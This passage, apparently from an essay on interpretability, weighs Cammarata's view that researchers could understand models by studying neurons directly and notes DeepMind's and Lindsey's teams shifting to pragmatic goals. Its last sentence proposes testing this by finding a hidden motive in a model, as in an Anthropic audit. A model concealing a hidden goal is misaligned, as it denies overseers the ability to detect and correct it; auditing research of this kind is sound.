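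If Cammarata is right, people could study a model's parts and rely less on a second model's description of them. But Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and someone could know what each neuron responds to without being able to follow a long calculation that involves millions of them. Two leading teams have become less confident about complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to more practical problems, and Lindsey's team has since made a similar change. A good test of Cammarata's view would be to give investigators only the neurons and ask them to find a hidden motive like the one in Anthropic's audit.
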